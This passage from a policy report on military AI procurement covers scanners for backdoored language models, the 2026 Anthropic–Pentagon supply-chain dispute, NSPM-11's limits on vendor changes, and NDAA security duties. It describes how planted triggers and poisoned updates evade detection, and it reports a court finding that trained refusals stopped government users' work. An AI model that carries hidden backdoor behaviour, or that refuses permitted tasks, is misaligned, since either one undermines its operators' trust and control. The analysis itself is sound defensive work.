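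Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed response and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The method may also miss triggers that are not fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of the scanner's premise that memorised text can reveal a backdoor. The model in that check had a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples of its unprompted text related to the backdoor. This suggests that memorised text reveals less when the trigger is a topic, though the check did not use the full scanner.

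The experiment closest to a military buyer's problem concerns updates from a supplier. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned a small model, with about 270 million weights, to produce many different updates. Some updates had a backdoor that made the model write code sending data requests to the wrong internet address. A script compared the weights before and after each update and listed the words that the change affected most. GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, then read this one-page list and a short brief on what the update was supposed to do.

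The method flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). When the brief said that the new address was intended, the method flagged only one of the 47. A buyer therefore needs a precise written order to compare the update with. The method found none of 48 backdoored updates that came as small files of extra weights. Running the model on six ordinary tasks and comparing its word probabilities with the old version's caught 41 of those 48, and 46 of the original 47. Bulut couldn't show that GPT-6 Astra did better than a short set of fixed rules applied to the same page.

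False alarms can come from harmless differences in training. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The same approach flagged two of six clean models whose developers had used different training settings, until Khilar corrected for the overall size of the weight changes. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified four of five backdoored models but marked the fifth, and all 17 clean models, as "suspicious".

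| Scanner | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed responses | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bulut, full updates, from the weights | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Khilar, after the correction | All | 0 of 6 |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 4 of 5 | 17 of 17, as "suspicious" |

Only Bulut tested enough clean models to give a useful estimate of the false-alarm rate, which is very probably below 5%.

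Some models that nobody has tampered with still have the weakness a scanner looks for. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural" trojans. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may learn to rely on the grass to recognise them, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. An alarm caused by a natural trojan is not evidence of sabotage, but it is still worth investigating.

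### The access a contract should secure

A military's chance of finding hidden behaviour depends heavily on what its contract lets it examine. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so it doesn't work on a model available only through a vendor's online interface, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Bulut's method needs the weights from before and after the update, plus some clean updates for comparison. The best AuditBench tool doesn't need the weights, but it must be able to send the model raw text, which a chat product may not allow. Checking for poisoned data requires reading the data itself, not just the dataset names in an AI bill of materials.

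The government presumably can't scan the weights of OpenAI's cloud-hosted models unless the company allows it. Scanning Claude Gov is technically possible, because the government or a contractor holds the files, but the contract would have to permit it.

Vendors have good reasons to resist sharing their weights and training data. The weights are among their most valuable property, and the original training data may be enormous and commercially secret. A reasonable compromise would be for the vendor to run the buyer's scanner in its own data centre while cleared government staff watch and record the hash of the scanned model. The contract could require more access for updates made specially for the military, because their training data is much smaller and much of it may already belong to the government.

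Khilar summarises mathematical proofs that, for some kinds of network, a person who constructs the weights can hide a backdoor that no practical audit would find, even with every weight available. These proofs don't cover an attacker who can only poison training data, and there is a theoretical argument that backdoors planted that way can be recovered. If so, a dishonest insider at the vendor is a harder problem than a stranger posting poisoned text on the internet. The contract therefore also needs to cover who can change the weights during development.

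### Laboratory backdoors and real ones

Researchers are mostly finding backdoors that they or other researchers planted, which probably makes the scanners' results too optimistic. Most of the test backdoors have a fixed trigger and work nearly every time. TrojAI's four best detectors for language models separated clean and backdoored models perfectly in the programme's own tests. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their performance varied, and in the worst case it was close to guessing. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out what situation would activate a known bad behaviour, and their methods also succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

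TrojAI found that weight analysis works less well on larger models, and it did not test language models with more than about seven billion weights. Bulut's main results come from a model that is tiny by commercial standards, and the attackers in those experiments did not try to evade the method.

In other ways, real backdoors might be easier to find. An outsider who poisons public text can't control the vendor's later training, which may weaken the backdoor. A broad secret loyalty would have to influence many conversations to be of much use, which gives people more chances to notice it. The auditors in these experiments also had small budgets. The AuditBench agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, and had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens. A current model with a week to work would probably do better.

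A public challenge by the trading firm Jane Street was closer to real conditions in some ways. The firm released three backdoored models, each with 671 billion weights, and invited strangers to find the triggers. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes cracking some of them by studying the weights after prompting had failed. Tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a search that didn't find the official triggers, and mentions false finds that the organisers reported, including stray German text. But the entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, whereas most models that a military buyer checks would not have one.

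### When compromised models are rare

If the Pentagon scanned 10,000 model updates, 10 of them compromised, with a scanner as accurate as Bulut's, it would catch 85% of the compromised updates, or 8.5 on average. It would also flag 2.2% of the 9,990 clean ones, or about 220. Only 3.7% of the roughly 228 alarms would be real.

Nobody knows the true share of compromised updates, and the result depends heavily on it.

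| Compromised updates per 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 220 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 85 | 218 | 28% |
| 500 | 425 | 209 | 67% |

The scan is still useful in the first case. An update that passes has about a one in 6,500 chance of being compromised, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. A flagged update has about a one in 27 chance, so staff know which updates to investigate.

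A second test with the same error rates would reduce the 228 alarms to about 12, of which seven would be real, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. However, the two tests together would catch only 72% of the compromised updates. In practice the mistakes are likely to overlap, because a natural trojan or an unusual training method could set off both tests. The second test should therefore use different evidence, such as the model's answers or its training data if the first test used the weights.

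An office that reviews 100 updates a year would get about two false alarms, which is manageable if it has decided beforehand how to handle them. If one update in 1,000 were compromised, rejecting every flagged update would mean throwing away about 26 good updates for each bad one. The military would do better to keep the previous version in service while staff run the second test and ask the supplier to explain the change.

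## The Anthropic dispute and the rule on vendor changes

A military often needs the supplier's agreement to keep an older version of a model in service. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought in public and then in two courts over how much say a supplier keeps once the military relies on its model. In June the White House set out its position in NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on AI in national security.

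### From negotiation to designation

The Pentagon had been using Claude under a looser policy than the one for ordinary customers. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, when talks began on deploying Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a contract "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

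Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording from December to March. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the company is both a danger and indispensable.

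Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' business with Anthropic.

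Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The department then sent two letters under two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the military's national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to the whole federal procurement system, as the law firm Jones Walker points out. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still sending Amodei contract wording and commented, "I think we are very close here".

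### What each side argued

Anthropic argued mainly from what its model could and couldn't do. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. The company also thought that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help remove Claude if the department preferred another vendor.

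Michael set out the Pentagon's objection in a four-page memorandum of 2 March, in which he wrote that Anthropic's terms would give the company an "operational veto" over lawful missions. He later explained that at a December meeting the company's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation in a conversation with another software vendor, although Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during combat.

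The two sides may have disagreed less about what the military would do than about who decides whether a mission falls within Anthropic's limits. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell says the department has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the department little. But the Pentagon did not want a commander to have to ask a company whether a particular mission was allowed. Thayer (2026) makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, saying that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the people planning operations. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, whom MeriTalk quotes, said that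 operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company".

According to an early analysis in Lawfare, Claude did raise real concerns about vendor reliability, but the designation would probably fail because it went further than the statute allowed. One court later agreed and the other did not.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. By early April a judge in California had blocked the wider ban, but an appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the second designation. So contractors couldn't use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Clearinghouse's history of the case, the appeals judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

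On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The statute before her concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The government's lawyers had also stopped arguing that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, because it had no way to reach a deployed model. They argued instead that it might send a "poisoned" update. Lin answered that many defence software vendors could hide something in an update. Anthropic differed only in having questioned the department and disagreed with it in public.

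Lin also found procedural faults. She saw no evidence that the department had considered milder measures, as the law requires. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was running the negotiations, when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. She also thought the government was not acting as if it really feared sabotage, since officials were meanwhile discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

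The worry about poisoned updates is reasonable, because current tests for planted behaviour are unreliable. But it is a reason to test every supplier's updates, since excluding one company does not protect against poisoned updates from its replacements.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) rests on a differently worded definition. Under this statute the risk can come from "any person", and the definition covers not only sabotage but also acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. The majority read "manipulate" and "deny" neutrally, so Anthropic's motives don't matter on its reading. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's definitions of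 manipulate as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and deny as "to decline to grant or allow".

Katsas found ample support for the department's decision. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were presumably one such case. The argument over the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation for speech as well. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas notes that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and that the department kept trying to buy more from it. The department acted only when the company refused a contract term.

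Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the statute as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, shares this concern.

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
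|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to the company | Too late | Prompt enough, with a fair chance to reply |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

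The judges also emphasised different facts about Claude, both accurate. Lin focused on the usage policy, which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means, and Katsas focused on refusals that had been trained into the weights. A trained refusal is already in the model on delivery, so only testing will reveal it. Before accepting the model, a buyer can run a few hundred prompts from its own missions and count the refusals, which takes fairly little effort.

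Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the second designation stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain despite the ruling in California.

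The department moved classified work off Anthropic without waiting for the courts. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports Michael's estimate on 10 September that about 90% of this work had moved to other vendors. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for turning sensor data into intelligence, had moved months earlier. Michael expected to finish by the end of September. The 180 days that the Chief Information Officer had allowed in March ran out on 1 September.

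### What NSPM-11 forbids

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June, while both cases were in progress. Its assurance clause requires national security agencies to ensure that no commercial entity or adversary has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, without the government's knowledge and approval.

The word "capability" makes the rule stricter than a ban on certain acts. OpenAI could promise not to change its filters without permission, but it would still be able to change them while it runs the service. Read literally, the rule therefore favours an arrangement like Claude Gov's, where the developer has no access after delivery. But agencies may achieve the result "through contractual clauses or other means", and a contractual clause can only forbid an act. Contracting officers will probably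 accept a promise, since the literal reading would rule out many cloud services that the Pentagon has just bought.

The punctuation also makes it unclear whether the words about knowledge and approval apply to everything in the list or only to material modification. On the narrower reading, a vendor must have no ability to switch a system off, even if an official has agreed to an emergency shutdown. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, takes the broader and more practical reading in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of commentaries by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

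The clause covers changes made by companies and adversaries but not by the government's own staff. An office can rewrite its system prompt every week without breaching it, although the effect on an analyst could be just as large as that of a change the clause covers. The clause also doesn't bind vendors directly. It binds agencies, so a vendor's duties depend on its contract. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the memorandum's principles will become contract requirements.

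An agency must end its contracts, as far as the law permits, with a company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. A single unapproved repair would be very unlikely to meet that standard. The requirement also covers the company's work as a subcontractor. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for an urgent operational need, and must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

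Even Claude Gov might not have complied. A refusal trained into the model might count as a way to "prevent use", particularly given the appeals court's reading of "deny". A legal right to end the contract when the customer breaks the usage policy might also count.

### What counts as a material change

The memorandum defines eleven terms, including "robustness" and "chain of command", but not "materially modify". Several kinds of change could qualify, and each leaves different evidence.

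| Change | Why it could be material | What a buyer needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Any answer may differ | The approved hash, and attestation if the vendor runs the model |
| An extra file of fine-tuned weights | Behaviour changes while the original files still match | A list of every file the system may load |
| A new input or output filter | It can block a task the model would have done | A version number for each filter, a log of refusals and a fixed set of test prompts |
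| An edited system prompt | It can change the model's role, limits and tools | The full text, or a hash of it, after every edit |
| Routing some queries to a cheaper model | Answers get worse under the same name | Evidence of which model answered each query |
| Retirement of the version | The assessed model disappears, perhaps replaced without notice | An end date in the contract and a warning before the name points to a successor |

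Changes to filters are probably the hardest to judge. Suppose an intelligence office keeps 200 prompts from its ordinary work, and the system refuses two of them. After the vendor updates a filter, the system refuses nine. The weights are identical and 191 prompts still work, so the vendor might honestly call the change minor. But the change is serious if the seven new refusals all concern explosives and the office's job is clearing mines. A definition based on components would cover this change only if it listed filters. Under a definition based on effects, the change would count as serious, but the office could show this only if it can run its prompts on the new filter before it goes live.

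The safest rule would require the vendor to report every change, however small, and let the buyer decide which ones need approval. If the vendor reports only the changes it considers material, the buyer may not learn about a new filter until its analysts complain. Reporting every change would create a lot of paperwork, but an automatic feed of version numbers and hashes would reduce it. The buyer could also agree to accept routine kinds of change, such as a new font in the chat window, without review.

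How the rule applies to retiring a model depends heavily on what the parties agreed beforehand. If the contract says that a version will run until 31 December, the government approved that date by signing. If the vendor switches the model off in June instead, the vendor has prevented its use. If the military holds the files, the model will keep working after the vendor retires it, but the vendor will stop repairing it and the licence may run out.

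### The deadlines

The White House gave agencies until 3 September (90 days) for some products and until 3 October (120 days) for others.

| Due in 2026 | Product | Who must produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director |
| 3 September | Revised directive on autonomy in weapons (3000.09) | Secretary of War |
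| 3 September | Classified annex | Not specified |
| 3 September | Plan for computing resources, including an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget director |
| 3 October | Procurement processes that bring in several vendors' newest models quickly | Secretary of War and intelligence agencies |
| 3 October | Joint risk strategy with baseline AI security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and NSA director |
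| 3 October | Standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence |

It is unclear which of these the agencies had finished by early December. The security practices and the TEVV methods go to White House officials for review before publication, so an agency could meet its deadline without the public seeing anything. The annex is secret, and some of the TEVV methods may be too.

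The governance policy is the natural place to define "materially modify". Without a common definition, each contracting officer has to write one, and a vendor with several military customers may face different versions of the rule. The TEVV methods must cover "conformity verification", which could include checking that a system in use still matches the one the testers approved.

### Urgent repairs and the right to leave

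Suppose a vendor learns on a Friday night that a certain phrase makes its model reveal passages from other users' documents. An engineer could write a filter in an hour, but if the official who approves changes is away until Monday, the vendor has to either leave the leak open all weekend or break its contract.

An agency could solve most of this by approving a category of repair in advance. The vendor would add a temporary filter, tell a duty officer immediately, and remove the filter if the office objects within a day. That seems compatible with "knowledge and approval". But the filter might also block legitimate requests from a unit during an operation, so for urgent military uses the duty officer should decide before the filter goes live. The White House defines "AI incident response" in the memorandum but never uses the term. Unless the annex or later guidance covers emergency repairs,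 each contract will have to cover them.

The loss of the vendor's power to withdraw its model is harder to remedy. A company that can switch off its model can stop somebody from using it to spy unlawfully on citizens. Without that power, it can protest, sue or decline to sell the next version, but none of these would stop the surveillance immediately.

A ban on withdrawal removes more protection when the vendor can see how its model is used. It removes very little with Claude Gov, because Anthropic could neither see misuse nor stop it. It would matter more for OpenAI, which helps run its own system and could discover misuse but, under the ban, be unable to act on it.

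The Pentagon has a good argument against letting a vendor withdraw suddenly. The vendor is unelected, and it might misunderstand an operation that it sees only in part or leave for commercial reasons, while soldiers would bear the consequences. The argument is much weaker against a vendor that wants to leave in an orderly way. A contract could let either side end the service with six months' notice, which is about how long the Pentagon took to move its own work. The company could then leave without any unit losing its tools overnight.

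The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for preventing it. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's language on civil liberties as "lip service". The officials who would catch misuse belong to the same chain of command as those who might order it. Evaluators outside the executive could provide a better check than a vendor, since they would not be deciding on behalf of a company.

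### Pinned versions and replaceable suppliers

A buyer can reduce its dependence on a vendor's goodwill by designing for it. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, start from the question of what a state must control when a private company supplies the model. They list six things:

- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model handles each task
- which version runs, and when it changes
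- what the system refuses or passes to a superior
- the logs and other records for audit
- final approval of any action.

A supplier can weaken this control without meaning any harm. It may improve a model in a way that changes the kinds of errors the model makes, or gain bargaining power simply because it could leave. Staff may also get used to the limits of one product and stop asking for anything else. Wei and Shu propose putting commercial models inside state-owned software that would choose the model, apply the military's limits, record the model's version and require a person to approve any consequential action.

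Version pinning means staying on one version until the buyer decides to move. The bridge office could pin its March version, run the June version alongside it, and switch only after repeating its snow tests. It should keep the March version for another winter in case it needs to switch back. A vendor that hosts the model will reasonably charge for keeping it available.

Pinning protects against unwanted changes but also keeps old faults, and it is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order to deploy new models within 30 days of release. An expiry date on each pinned version would help. When the date arrives, the office would have to test a successor or justify an extension in writing, so the old model wouldn't stay in service just because nobody had reviewed it.

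Wei and Shu propose testing whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, pulled out or lost its certification. To pass, the military needs models that give answers in a common format, so that other software doesn't depend on how one product formats its output. It also needs a reduced mode of operation for when no suitable model is available.

In February 2026 the Pentagon would probably have failed this test. Michael said in September that it had been "solely reliant on one model", and called that a mistake regardless of the dispute. Switching then took more than six months, even though Anthropic had offered to help. An abrupt departure by an uncooperative supplier would have been much worse. The department is better placed now that eight companies have agreements for its classified networks, but an agreement doesn't show that a company's model will work as a replacement.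 If three suppliers each release six models a year and the military wants all of them ready, it must assess 18 models a year instead of the six it would assess with one supplier.

Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. This is some evidence that replacing a model need not make the tools worse, but Michael gave no measurements and, as an official, had a strong incentive to present the move as a success.

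Wei and Shu's argument is conceptual, and they withhold the internal methods of their design as trade secrets. They don't show that a military can swap one model for another during a mission without losing accuracy. Prompts written for one model often work less well with another, and a shared format for the answers won't fix that. The state's own control software would also be a tempting target, because anyone who altered it could change the limits on every model at once. It therefore needs the same signatures, approvals and logs as the models.

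If the military can easily replace a supplier, a vendor's withdrawal is no longer a problem for it. But the worry about misuse grows slightly, because one vendor's refusal may change little except who supplies the model. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

### Whether better rules are enough

Both CFR commentators think Congress should be involved, but they see different problems. Nguyen regards NSPM-11 as a sensible response to dependence on technology that the government didn't design and can't replicate. The government attracts companies with large contracts, disciplines them with the threat of termination, and uses several rivals so that it doesn't rely on any one of them. It also builds its own means of testing what they deliver. Nguyen thinks the main gap is that nobody has settled who decides which uses are lawful. He wants Congress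 to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the accountability rules into statute, and to fund independent evaluation.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging military capabilities, sees more continuity than change between NSPM-11 and the Biden memorandum it replaced. He approves of holding commanders responsible, but questions whether anyone believes this administration will follow its own text or feel bound by rules that Congress sets. He also asks what the United States gains by losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

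If Horowitz is right, writing the rules into statute would help less than Nguyen hopes. The California record gives him some support. Congress had already required the Pentagon to consider milder measures before designating a supplier, and Lin found that the Pentagon had only asserted, in standard phrases, that none were available. The appeals court, however, was satisfied with how the Pentagon had used the second statute.

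Nguyen is more persuasive on vendor changes, and Horowitz on surveillance. The rule on vendor changes protects the government, which therefore has a strong reason to enforce it. An official who ignores an unapproved update puts their own mission at risk. But the rule on surveillance restrains the same people who would have to enforce it.

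## US defence laws and bills on AI model security

Congress put several duties on AI security into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy, before the White House issued its rule on vendor changes. These duties are statutory, so only Congress can repeal them, whereas a president can replace a memorandum such as NSPM-11 at any time. The act for fiscal year 2026 (FY2026) became law on 18 December 2025. Four of its sections set the Pentagon's main duties for securing and assessing AI models, and others deal with AI in the intelligence agencies.

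| Section | Duty | Who is bound | Deadline | Public sign of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Write and carry out a department-wide AI security policy; review current practice and report on it | Secretary of Defense | Policy: 16 June 2026. Report: 31 August 2026 | None apparent for either |
| 1513 | Write a security framework and put it into contract rules | Secretary of Defense, then AI contractors | No date for the framework or the rules. Status update: 16 June 2026 | None apparent |
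| 1532 | Keep out DeepSeek and other covered systems | The department and its contractors | A continuing ban | Nothing to hand over |
| 1533 | Set up an assessment team, write a framework, assess major systems | Secretary of Defense and the CDAO | In stages, from 1 June 2026 to 1 January 2028 | None apparent for the team |

The Pentagon must give its reports and briefings to congressional committees, which may have received documents that the public hasn't seen. The lack of a public record is therefore only weak evidence that the department missed a deadline.

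### One policy for the whole department

The Pentagon's existing guide to AI cybersecurity is mostly advisory and lets each office choose its controls. Congress went further in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), which directs the Secretary to "develop and implement" a single policy for AI systems and the models in them.

The policy must cover a list of threats set by Congress, some of them specific to AI. Some model file formats can hold program code, and in a model serialization attack that code runs as soon as a server loads the file. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. Model extraction means asking a model enough questions to build an imitation of it. The list also includes jailbreaks, data leakage, tampering and supply-chain attacks. Signature checks help mainly against tampering and supply-chain attacks, so a policy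 that dealt only with authentication would not satisfy the law.

The law's provision closest to authentication requires standards for testing, auditing and monitoring that protect systems "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The Pentagon could use this provision to make hash checks compulsory for systems in service, which its guide does not do. But the law doesn't mention hashes, signatures or attestation, and a general sentence about integrity might be enough to comply.

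The report due on 31 August covers more than the policy. It must assess current practice, identify gaps, examine commercial tools that protect AI while it is running, and set out what new powers or money the department needs. It must also assess the risk from unauthorised AI software, including models from companies in foreign countries of concern, so Congress would learn whether staff are using models the department never approved.

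Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* describes the report as three weeks away, and the department doesn't appear to have published it since. The policy was due only eleven weeks before the report, so even if the report arrived on time, it would mostly describe practices that predate the policy. The House had also passed its next defence bill in July, so only the negotiators on the final text could have used the findings.

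### Security rules for contractors

The department's own policy does little to protect a model while it is still on the developer's computers. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) addresses this by requiring the Secretary to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for contractors, covering insider threats, poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. The Pentagon must then amend its acquisition regulations (DFARS), "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow the framework.

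The definitions are broad. The covered technology includes source code, model weights, training data, training methods and the software used to evaluate a model. A covered company is one that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under "a contract or other agreement" with the department. The words "or other agreement" matter because DFARS generally doesn't govern the prototype agreements through which the Pentagon buys much of its new technology. The Pentagon could write the same duties into each of those agreements.

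A developer that sells only through a cloud provider may still fall outside the definition, because it has no agreement with the department. The cloud provider would be covered for storing and hosting the model. The developer would have to protect the weights during training if the provider's contract passed that duty on to it.

Congress wanted the most capable systems protected about as strictly as the government's own national security systems, and it set less demanding terms for the rest. The rules must be proportionate to the risk and "narrowly tailored" to what each company does, and the Secretary must weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development.

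The section sets no deadline for any of these requirements, including the framework itself, although the framework must contain a timetable.

### What a contractor's certificate covers

Congress asked the Pentagon to build the framework on existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under CMMC, a defence contractor shows that it protects certain government information on its own computers. At the middle of the programme's three levels, it must meet 110 requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. These include rules on who can log in, what the logs record and how the company responds to a break-in. A full certificate lasts three years, and the company must affirm each year that it still complies.

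The Pentagon is supposed to extend the CMMC programme to AI while it reconsiders how much of the programme to keep, and the programme's history suggests that the extension could be slow. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) traces the programme to the defence law for fiscal year 2020 and notes that the Pentagon finished the rules only in autumn 2025. Many contractors were still unprepared. On 13 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner, the Pentagon suspended the second phase, which was due to start on 10 November and would have made outside assessments a condition of many new contracts. It also began a review intended to reduce the programme's burden while preserving security.

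Even a complete CMMC would leave most questions about a model unanswered. Suppose the company that makes the bridge-damage model has strong passwords, good logs and a locked server room, and earns a certificate in January. In February an engineer downloads a poisoned public collection of photographs and uses it to train the next version. The certificate remains valid and accurate. If the company releases a new model every month, it will release 36 before the certificate expires, without the assessors having to examine any of them.

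CMMC may not cover the computers that matter most, which are those used to train models. It is meant to protect the government's information, and a company that trains a general-purpose model on public text may have none on its training machines. The new framework would close this gap if it follows the law's definition, which covers weights and training data regardless of who owns them.

A company's security is still some evidence that its models haven't been tampered with. An intruder who can't get into the training system can't alter the weights there, and a signature made on a well-guarded machine deserves more trust than one made on an open network. The certificate makes tampering less likely across everything the company produces, but an office still needs a hash and a test result for the version it receives.

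### Excluding models by country

The ban in section 1532 is based on where a model comes from, which avoids the problem of examining the model itself. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the department may not use or acquire covered AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Congress named DeepSeek and High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* adds that contractors may not use the prohibited systems either. The Secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for work such as counterterrorism and counterintelligence. A separate section requires the removal of DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems.

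There is a good argument for excluding a company outright. Tests for hidden behaviour miss some backdoors, and a developer who controls the whole training process can probably hide one better than an outsider can. A government can also order a company to cooperate after its model has passed every test. Exclusion deals with both problems with almost no downside, provided that an alternative can do the job.

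The weight given to a clean test should depend on where the update comes from, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one in 1,000 updates from trusted suppliers is compromised, but one in 20 from companies under a hostile government. With a scanner as accurate as Bulut's, an update that passes has about a one in 6,500 chance of being compromised if it comes from a trusted supplier, and about one in 125 if it comes from the other group. A hostile developer would presumably also test its work against known scanners before sending it, so the real risk from that group would be higher.

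A rule based on a model's country of origin also misses some risks. Companies everywhere train on text from the public internet, and poisoned documents in it can affect an American model as easily as a Chinese one. A spy may also work for an American company. The rule depends on knowing where a model came from, which can be difficult once a developer publishes its weights. Anybody can download DeepSeek's open models, train them further, compress them and release the result under another name.

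For example, a small contractor might offer the bridge office a model it built in Virginia by fully fine-tuning DeepSeek's weights. The model's hashes would no longer match DeepSeek's files, so a list of banned hashes wouldn't catch it. A bill of materials would show the model's origin if the contractor filled it in honestly. The office could also compare the weights directly, because a fine-tuned model usually stays numerically close to the original. That check would fail if the contractor had instead trained an American model on the DeepSeek model's answers, because the American model's weights wouldn't be derived from DeepSeek's.

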